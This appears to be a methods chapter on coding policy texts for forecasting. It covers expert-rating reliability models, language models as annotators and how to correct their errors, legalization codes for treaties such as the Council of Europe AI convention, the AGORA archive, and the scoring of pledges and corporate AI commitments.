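Some indicators require knowledge that isn't in any one text, such as how free journalists were in a given country in 1950. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) asks more than 3,000 experts to score countries year by year on over 100 scales. Because experts differ in strictness and reliability, V-Dem combines their scores with an item response model instead of a simple average. The model estimates the quality of the raters along with the thing they are rating. *What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) explains the model and tests which experts are reliable according to its estimates.

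The model assumes that each country has a true but unobserved level of, say, press freedom in each year. Each expert perceives that level with some random error, and the expert's personal thresholds turn the perception into a score. The probability that expert *r* gives score *k* is

Pr(score = *k*) = Φ(γ(*r*,*k*) − β(*r*)*z*) − Φ(γ(*r*,*k* − 1) − β(*r*)*z*)

Here *z* is the true level, on a scale where 0 is average. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The γ terms are the expert's thresholds, which are higher for a strict expert. β is the expert's reliability, which is lower when the expert's random errors are larger.

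Suppose two experts rate how well companies follow their safety frameworks as "poorly", "partly" or "fully". Both have thresholds of −1 and 1, but one has a reliability of 2 and the other 0.5. Each has a 16% chance of choosing "fully" for an average company (*z* = 0). For a better company (*z* = 1), the chance is 84% for the more reliable expert and 31% for the other. The more reliable expert is therefore 5.3 times as likely to choose "fully" for the better company as for the average one, and the other expert only 1.9 times as likely, so the model gives the more reliable expert's rating more weight.

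The model estimates experts' reliability from how closely their scores match those of others who scored the same cases, after adjusting for differences in strictness. It would therefore give a low reliability estimate to an expert who disagreed with the others because only she knew about a secret breach, and a high one to experts who all made the same mistake.

Marquardt and colleagues tested whether experts' backgrounds and coding habits were related to their reliability on six randomly chosen scales. Experts who varied their scores more were more reliable on all six, perhaps because they paid attention to changes over time. Experts who were more confident in their scores were more reliable on five. Those who called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic were less reliable on four, though the difference was usually small. Gender, age, type of employer and the number of scores an expert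 gave had little or no consistent relationship with reliability. Experts with professional degrees, such as law degrees, were more reliable than those with PhDs on four scales, but few experts had professional degrees.

Reliability also depends on the case being scored. In the earlier working paper, *What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018), the country and year alone explained 16% to 19% of the variation in reliability. Some of an expert's apparent unreliability may therefore come from scoring a difficult country.

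Someone recruiting a panel on AI policy could use a version of the Sweden and North Korea test. For example, a candidate who thinks the Seoul commitments are legally binding, or that SB 53 isn't, should probably not judge compliance with either. The full model would be hard to use for a panel of seven reviewers, like the one behind the AI Safety Index, because there would be too few ratings to estimate each reviewer's strictness and reliability well. A simple average is a reasonable substitute. When Benoit and colleagues fitted a similar model to their manifesto codes, its document scores correlated at 0.95 or above with simple averages.

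### Giving a codebook to a language model

A researcher codes with a language model by giving it the codebook and the text in a prompt and asking for a code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used a prompt template with seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the exact wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

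The researcher should also record everything that could change the model's answer. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to code 49 policy documents, reports the date of the calls, the prompts and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Each call contained a whole document, the longest almost 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text). This is slower than sending excerpts, but it lets the model see definitions that appear far from the clause being coded.

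The 2026 tests of language models as coders seem to conflict. Nakamura and colleagues took yes/no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers coded the texts. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models and the students also tended to disagree about the same texts.

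Li and Fang used 150,000 quasi-sentences from manifestos in 48 countries and asked models to choose among the Manifesto Project's 56 categories. The models often found the right policy area but the wrong category within it:

| Model | Exact category | Policy area |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 53% |
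| Four cheaper models | 21% to 34% | 38% to 57% |

These results are for a subset of 30,000 sentences. A smaller model that the Manifesto Project trained on its own coded texts chose the exact category for 52% of sentences in a different subset. Li and Fang note that Halterman and Keith had also found that open-weight models applied political science codebooks poorly when given only instructions, and improved with training.

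Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A yes/no question has one boundary, while the 56 categories have dozens. Li and Fang also made the task harder than ordinary coding by including many sentences from rare categories and showing each sentence without its context. They ran the models on low reasoning settings and didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark treats the project's original codes as correct, but the project's own coders matched the master coding on only 47% to 60% of units, so even a very good coder would probably score well below 100%.

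The comparison with human coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study also has a weakness. The coders were the researchers, three PhD students working from codebooks they had written with help from GPT-5.5 and laid out according to advice on prompting models. Those instructions may suit models better than people. The main results still held for three studies that had detailed codebooks of their own.

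When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the students and between students and models. Agreement also depends on how much judgment a question requires. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of AI incidents, two coders agreed on the mechanism for stopping the system in 80% of incidents (kappa 0.46), but on feasibility in only 60% (kappa 0.32).

### Models on AI governance documents

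Projects that use language models to code AI policy differ mainly in how much people check the models' work. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Claude Opus found candidate provisions in legal texts and proposed codes. A researcher checked each one against the original source before it entered the dataset, and expert reviewers could overrule the result. AGORA is more cautious and uses a language model only to draft summaries, while people assign the codes.

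*Wording Matters* (2026), a study of how rules on generative AI affect teachers and students, covers 694 policy documents. Three AI agents looked for passages that expressed any of nine rules, a fourth checked the results and a fifth settled disagreements, all running on GPT-6 Astra. They found 11,017 passages. A researcher reviewed 320 of these in context and could see the code the agents had assigned and their reasoning.

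Reviewing the passages that the agents found can reveal wrong codes but not passages the agents missed. Finding those would require people to code whole documents, and the researchers judged that coding enough of them would be prohibitively expensive. The researcher also saw the assigned codes while reviewing, so a blind check of 50 passages might measure accuracy better than an open check of 320.

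Models find rules more easily than they describe them. When *Executable Governance for AI* tested GPT-5-mini on policy texts that people had marked up, the model identified passages containing rules with an F1 score of 0.97. The similarity between its descriptions and the human ones was only 0.54, both for who had to act and for what they had to do. A second pass to check and repair the output raised these scores to 0.66 and 0.56.

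### How a choice of model can change a conclusion

Li and Fang found that models often code support for business incentives as support for market regulation. Incentives count as right-wing and regulation as left-wing, so each mistake both lowers the right-wing total and raises the left-wing one. Suppose support for incentives makes up 10% of a party's manifesto. A model that miscodes 30% of that text as regulation lowers the party's left–right score by 6 points, while a model that miscodes 10% lowers it by 2. A researcher who switched models between elections could report a 4-point shift in a party that hadn't moved.

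A model with higher overall accuracy can do worse on a particular category. The most common mistake by all eight models was to code opposition to economic growth as environmental protection. The cheaper GPT, Gemini and Qwen models miscoded 38% to 51% of the anti-growth sentences this way, while the stronger ones, which were more accurate overall, miscoded 60% to 64%. Upgrading could therefore give someone studying green parties worse data.

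Small changes in a language model's setup can also change its codes. In six comparisons, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 24% to 36% of individual codes, but overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Listing the categories in a different order changed 24% of one model's codes, again with almost no effect on its accuracy. Researchers who need only the model's overall accuracy can ignore these changes, but when a forecast question depends on one clause, the order of the categories can decide the outcome.

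### Why several runs are not several coders

Three runs of one model are less independent than three separate coders, because each run has the same training and usually the same prompt. If the model has learned to read "will strive to" as a firm promise, all three runs will probably agree on the wrong code, and taking the majority won't correct it. Agreement between runs measures stability, which Benoit's slides rank as the weakest kind of reliability because it only tests whether a coder is consistent with itself. In the *Wording Matters* study, the agents that checked and settled the codes used the same model as the agents that proposed them, so they probably shared many of its misreadings.

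Models from different companies are more independent, but not fully. Li and Fang tested eight models from four companies, and all eight most often made the same mistake about anti-growth sentences. Agreement between such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have never discussed the codebook.

Disagreement between models is still useful because it gives good reason to distrust their labels. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents, the researchers had planned to check their model, Qwen3.5, against hand-coded posts, but used Claude Sonnet as a second coder instead. The two models' kappa was 0.37 on the study's main label and 0.13 on one of its subtypes, and the researchers treated their findings on that subtype as the least reliable. Without the hand-coded posts, however, they couldn't tell which model was wrong.

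### Correcting a model's errors with a hand-coded sample

A team that needs an overall figure, such as the share of clauses that contain a firm promise, can use an imperfect model and correct for its mistakes. Egami and colleagues call one version of this design-based supervised learning. The model codes everything, people code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and the team uses the differences between the two sets of codes to adjust the model's estimate.

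Suppose a model codes 1,000 clauses and finds firm promises in 300, or 30%. People then code 100 of the clauses, chosen at random:

| | People: firm | People: not firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: firm** | 24 | 10 |
| **Model: not firm** | 4 | 62 |

In the sample, people coded 28% of clauses as firm and the model coded 34%, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from the model's 30% for all clauses gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

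The team could have ignored the model and reported the hand-coded 28%, but the sample happened to contain too many clauses that the model labels firm, 34% instead of 30%. The correction adjusts for this. It also lowers the standard error from about 4.5 points to 3.7, about what the team would get from hand-coding 150 clauses without a model. A more accurate model would lower it further. With a useless model, the corrected estimate would still be right on average but less precise than the hand-coded one.

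Comparing groups requires correcting the code for each clause. A clause that nobody hand-coded keeps the model's code, 1 or 0. For a hand-coded clause, the model's code is subtracted from the human code, the difference is divided by the chance of being in the sample (here 1 in 10), and the result is added to the model's code. A false "firm" becomes 1 − 10 = −9 and a missed one becomes 0 + 10 = 10. These values look strange for single clauses, but they give the corrected total of 300 − 10 × 10 + 4 × 10 = 240, or 24% of the 1,000 clauses.

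This can reverse a finding. Suppose half of the clauses come from companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the model codes 36% of their clauses and 24% of the others' as firm promises. Researchers would conclude that signatories make firm promises more often. But suppose all of the model's false positives are in the signatories' clauses, perhaps because those companies often write "will strive to", and its misses are split evenly between the two groups. The corrected figures are then 20% for signatories and 28% for the others, even though the model coded 86% of the sample correctly.

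The sample has to be random, or at least the team has to know each clause's chance of selection. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people code the texts on which several models disagree, which is a good way to find vague rules in a codebook. A team that wants to use the same hand codes for the correction can give disputed clauses a 50% chance of selection and the others 5%, and divide by those probabilities instead.

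The correction also assumes that the hand codes are right. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right code, and instead use the disagreement between models to calculate a range for the final estimate. This method resembles coding a clause once strictly and once leniently, except that the readings come from the models. It could miss an ambiguity if all the models give the same reading.

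None of this helps with a question about one clause. A resolver who knows that 24% of a thousand clauses contain firm promises still doesn't know whether OpenAI's clause on misalignment does. Two people should code that clause independently, which is quick because there is so little text. The model is more useful for searching, since people get tired and skip pages. A model that read every document on the codebook's list would probably have found the statement on page 90 of the technical report, and the two people could then have coded it in a few minutes.

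## Coding treaties and laws

Political scientists have been coding treaties for decades, much longer than company safety frameworks have existed. For about twenty years, their standard estimate was that allies usually abandon each other in war. That estimate was wrong, largely because nobody had coded what the allies had promised.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Most scholars who measure how binding an agreement is start from *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) by Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, which uses three dimensions. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind the parties. Precision is how clearly the rules define what the parties must, may or may not do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to others to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree:

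| Dimension | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | An unconditional legal duty | A duty with reservations or escape clauses | A statement that nobody intends to be legally bound |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Broad areas of discretion | Nobody can tell whether conduct complies |
| Delegation | Courts issue binding decisions | Arbitrators or mediators give non-binding views | The parties bargain among themselves |

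An agreement can score high on one dimension and low on another. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise but not legally binding. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but delegates little authority.

These dimensions overlap with the codes for company clauses. Precision covers most kinds of unclear wording, and delegation is close to the code for who judges. Obligation differs from verb strength because it also depends on legal status. For example, "must" in OpenAI's framework is a firm verb but has no legal force of its own, although SB 53 can now give it some.

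Abbott and colleagues gave ordered examples for their scheme but no decision rules, so two coders can rank the same treaties identically and still disagree about where "high" begins. Finnemore and Toope (2001) objected that the scheme leaves out much of what makes law effective, such as whether people consider a rule legitimate.

### Three treaty datasets

The large treaty datasets mostly avoid these broad judgments by asking many narrow questions. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Coders answered several hundred questions about each one, such as whether it allows withdrawal. Because the sample is random, its percentages describe treaties in those fields generally. Koremenos found that only about half of agreements say how to settle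 disputes, so treaties without a court are common.

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) covers more than 600 military alliances formed since 1815. Its basic unit is the alliance, but coders start a new phase when the members change their obligations substantially. Phases would suit company frameworks too, since a company can change its promises several times without renaming the document.

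Dür, Baccini and Elsig introduced the Design of Trade Agreements dataset (DESTA) in 2014, when it covered 587 agreements. Two people separately coded each agreement on about 100 items in ten areas, such as services and public procurement. The team also built a depth index from 0 to 7, which gives an agreement one point for removing nearly all tariffs and one for substantive provisions in each of six other areas. Seven yes/no answers are easier to reproduce than a single judgment about depth, but the index counts every area equally, a weakness it shares with AI company scorecards.

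### What allies had promised

In 1980 Alan Sabrosky compared alliances with the wars their members fought and found that allies fought alongside each other only 27% of the time. Later writers took this to mean that states break about three-quarters of their alliance commitments, but many alliances don't require members to fight. Some commit members only to neutrality, non-aggression or consultation, and others apply only if a particular enemy attacks first.

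Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, coded what each treaty said. For each war, they checked what the ally had promised and whether the war met the treaty's conditions before judging whether the ally had kept its promise. By this measure, states kept their alliance commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

The rate can move this far even when the partners' behavior is the same in both counts. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 cases of an ally at war, and the partner joins in 27 of them, a rate of 27%. Of the other 73 partners, 30 had made promises that the war didn't trigger, 25 had promised neutrality and stayed neutral, and 18 broke their word. Excluding the 30 untriggered cases leaves 27 + 25 = 52 kept promises out of 70, or 74%.

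Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral when they went to war in 1914, arguing that the treaty was defensive and Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia. A coder who checks only whether allies fought together would record a broken promise, even though the promise arguably never applied under the treaty's terms.

An error this large makes forecasts much less accurate. If promises are kept 74.5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 27% will average a Brier score of about 0.42, compared with 0.19 for one who always says 74.5%. A scorecard on AI companies would repeat Sabrosky's mistake if it recorded a broken promise whenever a company released a risky model without pausing, because many companies say in their frameworks only that they may consider a pause.

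The 74.5% rate does not hold for every period, however. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, also compared conduct with treaty obligations and extended the period to 2003. They found a rate of 66% before the Second World War and only 22% from 1945. Wars are also a biased sample of alliances, since an enemy who expects an ally to fight may not attack. Careful coding corrected the old estimate, but forecasters still need a base rate from cases like their own.

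### When high compliance means little

Compliance figures can also overstate a treaty's effect even when the coding is correct. In the early 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states comply with most treaties most of the time, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or delay. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance may be high because most treaties require little. They define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If neither side planned to build more than 95 missiles, for example, both would comply with a treaty capping each at 100, but the treaty would not change how many they built.

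They also argue that the more an agreement requires, the more a state usually gains by cheating while the others comply, so deep agreements need stronger punishments than shallow ones. Success with shallow agreements therefore doesn't show that deep ones would work without enforcement.

Coders can record what a state was already doing when it signed a treaty, although they can't observe what it would have done without one. They can also record what companies were doing before an AI law took effect. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, just before SB 53 began requiring large developers to have one. If every large developer publishes a framework in 2027, a forecaster who predicted this should score well, but the result will be weak evidence that the law changed anything.

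A rule that only requires an actor to continue its current practice has no depth at first, but it gains depth when the actor wants to abandon that practice. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and a law requiring the company to keep its existing policy would have prevented that. Coders should therefore date their depth codes and expect them to change.

### The Council of Europe convention: stages

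A treaty passes through several legal stages, and coders need a separate field for each:

| Stage | Council of Europe AI convention, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 5 September 2024 |
| Signed | 21 signatories: 15 member states, 5 other states and the EU |
| Ratified | 2 of the 5 needed: the EU on 15 May 2026 and, according to the Council of Europe's list of recent treaty changes, Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October 2026 (1 of the 3 member states needed) |
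| In force | No |
| Parties now bound to carry it out | None |

Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No EU country has signed in its own name, so anyone counting the countries that the treaty will cover has to decide whether to count the EU as one party or 27 countries. The EU counts once toward the treaty's threshold.

Secondary sources often confuse the stages. In August 2025, Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* stating that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified, but none of them had, and France isn't on the list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*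 (European Interest, 2026) reports a vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed in 2024 and the remaining step was ratification. A language model searching the web for an answer could easily find either page, so a question should name the official register as its source.

The three-month waiting period can also mislead forecasters. For the convention to enter into force by the end of 2027, the last necessary ratification must arrive by 31 August 2027. If it arrived on 1 September, the convention would enter into force on 1 January 2028, and a question asking whether it would do so by the end of 2027 would resolve no.

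### The convention's three codes

Obligation under the convention is fairly high. The text uses "shall" for most duties, and the only reservation it allows concerns how federal states divide responsibilities. But any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

The convention's precision is low. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur 14 times, nine of them in the chapters on what states must do. Delegation is low too. A conference of the parties' representatives can make recommendations on interpretation, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No court has jurisdiction over disputes under the convention. Each party must set up its own independent body to oversee compliance.

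Abbott and colleagues put an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the framework convention on national minorities, in the same group of high obligation, low precision and low delegation. A single code per treaty hides large differences between articles, though, and forecasters need the article-level codes:

| Article | Duty on each party | Obligation | Precision | Can outsiders code compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
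| 12 | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable AI | Weak | Low | Hardly ever |
| 13 | Parties are "called upon" to enable supervised test environments | None | Low | No, because doing nothing breaks no duty |
| 16(4) | Assess the need to ban certain uses | Firm on assessing, none on banning | Low, with no date or format | Only if the party publishes an assessment |
| 24(1) | Report within two years of becoming a party | Firm | High | Yes |
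| 26(1) | Set up or name an effective oversight body | Firm | Mixed | Yes for whether it exists, no for whether it is effective |

Even the reporting duty is easy to code wrongly. The EU ratified in May 2026, but it becomes a party only when the convention enters into force, so the two-year period for its report hasn't started. The best questions for forecasters are about procedure, and their answers measure very little of whether people are better protected from AI.

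Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's abstract wording doesn't entail weaker obligations, because the treaty requires states to act consistently with human rights law. But she finds that the drafters lowered the concrete level of protection during negotiations. A 2020 study for the Council of Europe had given reasons for choosing a framework convention, including that detailed rules might be premature and that states would be more willing to join. The convention allows further instruments to supplement it. The ozone treaties developed this way, with a vague convention in 1985 and the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. A low precision code therefore describes the treaty as it is now and doesn't predict how it will develop.

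### Exemptions and declarations

The convention's three exemptions work differently. National defence is outside its scope. So is research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security activities, which means it may choose to. These activities are still understood to respect international law and democratic institutions.

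Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the third of these as a "blanket exemption", but quotes the clause as protecting "national interests". The treaty's phrase is "national security interests", which is much narrower. The criticism still has merit because no outside body decides what counts as national security. If a party withholds an AI system from oversight on those grounds, coders should record "not applicable" and note that the party made the judgment itself.

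When states sign or ratify the convention, they must declare how they will address private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Because the same article imposes different requirements on different parties, the coding unit should be one article for one party. Parties can also amend their declarations at any time, so each code needs a date.

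The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted before signing. By the test of Downs and colleagues, the convention is therefore shallow for the EU, at least as it applies to companies. It could become deeper if the EU later weakened the Act, because the treaty duties would remain. Bosnia and Herzegovina isn't bound by the Act, so the same articles may require it to pass new law.

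### The US–China understanding on military AI

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters reported his remarks (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and many other outlets followed. All these reports depend on one official's account, so coders should count them as one piece of evidence. Neither government is known to have put the agreement in writing.

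*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent at more length, saying that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The first half of the statement covers every decision and the second only major ones. A patrol drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the first half but probably not the second, and it may break neither if its software is too simple to count as SI. A coder also can't tell from "involved" whether a person must approve each strike or only set the drone's limits beforehand.

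| Item | Code |
|---|---|
| A US official stated publicly that the leaders had agreed | Yes, on 20 November 2026 |
| A joint or national written statement after the talks contains the agreement | None known |
| Obligation | No evidence that either side meant to bind itself legally |
| Precision | Low for Bessent's version. The agreed wording, if any, is unknown. |
| Delegation | None announced |
| Either side has kept the agreement | Cannot be determined (unclear text, and probably hidden facts as well) |

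The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI has no known written version. It may still be legally binding, since international law can give force to unwritten agreements, but coders have no text to divide into units. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The two governments have written down other agreements. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a numbered list published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, states that the leaders "intend to attend each other's meetings". A coder can rate the strength of that verb and later check whether the leaders attended. The governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set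 up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A question about whether they announce that the channel is working would be easy to resolve. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. That commitment is also narrower than Bessent's, although outsiders would still struggle to verify it.

The workable questions about the November understanding are about whether governments publish specific text, such as "Will both governments publish, by 31 December 2027, a statement that a human must approve any use of AI to launch a military strike?" A question about whether either country breaks the understanding should not open until there is wording to judge a breach against.

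### AGORA, an archive of AI laws

Forecasters coding national laws can start from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). It launched in July 2024 with 168 annotated documents, and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that hosts it, now says the collection has more than 1,000. AGORA includes laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. Screeners exclude older general laws and documents that mention AI only in passing. For example, they would leave out the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but include a regulation applying it to AI. When a huge law contains a few AI provisions, as the annual US defence authorisation acts do, they enter those provisions as separate documents.

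*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, groups its 77 codes into five categories: the risk factors a document governs, the harms it aims to prevent, its governance strategies, its incentives for compliance, and the sectors it covers. The paper instructs annotators to code only operative text, and only what that text states or clearly implies.

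The codes record a document's topics but only partly record how binding it is. For example, the "Evaluation" code applies to text "requiring, encouraging, etc." the evaluation of AI systems, so it would cover both a state law that forces developers to test their models and a resolution that invites them to. Someone forecasting mandatory testing laws could use the code to find candidate documents but would need a separate obligation code to resolve the question.

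Arnold and colleagues also tested reliability properly, by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. They report a Guilford's G of 91.4 and an AC1 of 0.83, with lows of 71.4 and 0.43 for the worst code. These statistics seem to be mislabeled. For yes/no codes, G is twice the raw agreement minus 1, and AC1 can't be lower than G. If 91.4% and 71.4% are raw agreement, G comes to 0.83 and 0.43, the values reported as AC1. So the pairs probably agreed on 91.4% of codes, and the reported AC1 is probably G.

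That is a good result, though less impressive than it looks, because the average document had only 10.2 of the 77 codes. If the test documents were typical, kappa would be about 0.63, and two coders would each assign about ten codes to a document, with about seven in common. On the code with the least agreement, they agreed on about 15 of 21 documents. Guessing would produce agreement on between 10 and 11 if yes and no were equally common.

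The test covered codes for whole documents, but the archive now codes most documents segment by segment. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs AGORA, annotators code each segment without considering cross-references or defined terms. This simplifies the work, but a duty in SB 53 on "large frontier developers" means little without the definition. The test also didn't cover the decision to include a document in the archive, which a single person makes.

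Coverage matters even more than coding errors for questions about the number of laws. At launch, 140 of AGORA's 168 annotated documents, or 83%, were US federal laws or regulations or parts of them, mostly from 2021 or later. AGORA still aims for complete coverage only of US federal documents since 2020, and collects state and foreign ones as it can. If the number of state laws in AGORA doubles next year, the states may have passed more laws, or the staff may have had time to add old ones. Teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University are now joining Purdue University in working on AGORA, which should improve coverage but also makes it more likely that an increase comes from adding old laws.

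Two AGORA fields are easy to misread. The "Enacted" status includes laws that have not yet taken effect, so New York's RAISE Act counts as enacted even before that happens on 1 January 2027. Forecasters who use prediction markets on US legislation also have to distinguish between when a law passes and when it applies. According to the documentation, the "Primarily applies to the public sector" column is true when a document mainly governs the private sector, so anyone who filters by the name alone may get the opposite of what they wanted.

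A question that relies on AGORA should name the release, such as version 1.30.0 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), and count only documents enacted within fixed dates. Restricting the question to federal law would avoid most of the coverage problem. AGORA includes only written documents, so it can't be used for questions about the November understanding between Trump and Xi.

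## Deciding whether a commitment was kept

Forecasters can use AGORA to find out what a law requires, but not whether anyone obeyed it. Judging compliance requires evidence about conduct and rules for assessing that evidence. Political scientists have worked on such rules for decades to determine whether parties keep their election promises.

### Election pledges

Researchers who study campaign pledges count a statement as a pledge only if it commits the party to an action or outcome that someone could later check. They would count "We will hire 5,000 more nurses" but not "We will stand up for nurses." They then record each pledge as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or not fulfilled.

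Coders can disagree about whether a statement is a pledge and about whether the party fulfilled it, so researchers need to test agreement on both. Suppose a second coder identifies 80% of the statements that the first coder counted as pledges, and gives 90% of those the same fulfilment code. The second coder has reproduced only 72% of the first coder's records, but a test of the fulfilment codes alone would show 90% agreement.

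In *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues applied common definitions to over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties outside government. Parties that governed alone had the highest fulfilment rates, with or without a majority in the legislature. Coalition parties were most likely to fulfil pledges when they held the post of chief executive and when another governing party had made a similar pledge.

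These results suggest that forecasters should ask how much control the promiser has over the outcome. *Governing together in good and bad times* (Thomson and Costello, 2015), a study of Irish governments from 1977 to 2011, makes a similar point about coalition parties, whose ability to keep promises depends on their partners' agreement and on which posts they hold. AI companies also make promises that depend on others. For example, a company can share safety information with a government only if an agency is willing to receive it.

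A "partly fulfilled" rating doesn't settle a forecast question that requires a yes or no. Suppose a party made 100 pledges, and researchers record 50 as fulfilled, 20 as partly fulfilled and 30 as not fulfilled. The party kept 70% of its pledges if "partly" counts as yes and 50% if it counts as no. A forecaster who gave every pledge a 60% chance would have an average Brier score of 0.22 under the first rule. Under the second, the score would be 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Question writers can avoid this ambiguity by setting a threshold in the question, such as "at least 4,000 more nurses".

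According to a summary of *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, most citizens doubt that parties keep their pledges, but people can often judge accurately whether a party kept a specific pledge. This is mildly encouraging for forecast questions, because a resolver with a low opinion of AI companies might still judge a narrow promise fairly.

Fulfilment rates cover only promises specific enough to count as pledges. The promise of "protecting children" that 16 AI companies made to the White House would probably not have qualified.

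### How the White House study worked

Wang and colleagues wanted to score all eight White House commitments, including the vague ones. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the text and wrote criteria for scoring each one as a yes. For "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met this test. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

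For each company, the researchers collected the main documents, such as model cards, policies and blog posts. They then used an AI search tool to look for more evidence on each indicator, and read the sources it found.

The final average is 53.3% (256 yes codes out of 480), but the abstract of the full paper gives 52%, and the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%.

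| Commitment | Indicators | Yes codes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
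| Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The abstracts give the average for weight security as 17%, not 23%. The difference comes from how the researchers treated Palantir, to which the commitment arguably didn't apply.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so the members also disclosed more about other things.

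### What counts as evidence

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies published, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. If a whistleblower had proved that a company left its weights unprotected, for example, the company's score wouldn't have changed. The researchers considered this rule fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The rule suits a scorecard about disclosure but is poor at detecting breaches, because companies rarely publish evidence that they broke a promise.

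Even with company documents only, the scorers had to decide how closely a disclosure matched the promise:

| What the company disclosed | Indicator | Code and reason |
|---|---|---|
| IBM sells related security services to clients | Insider threat detection | No, because IBM didn't clearly disclose using them for its own models |
| Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure | Limiting access to weights | No, because infrastructure isn't weights |
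| Apple intends to label AI-generated images | Watermarking of images | No, because Apple gave no evidence that it had done so |
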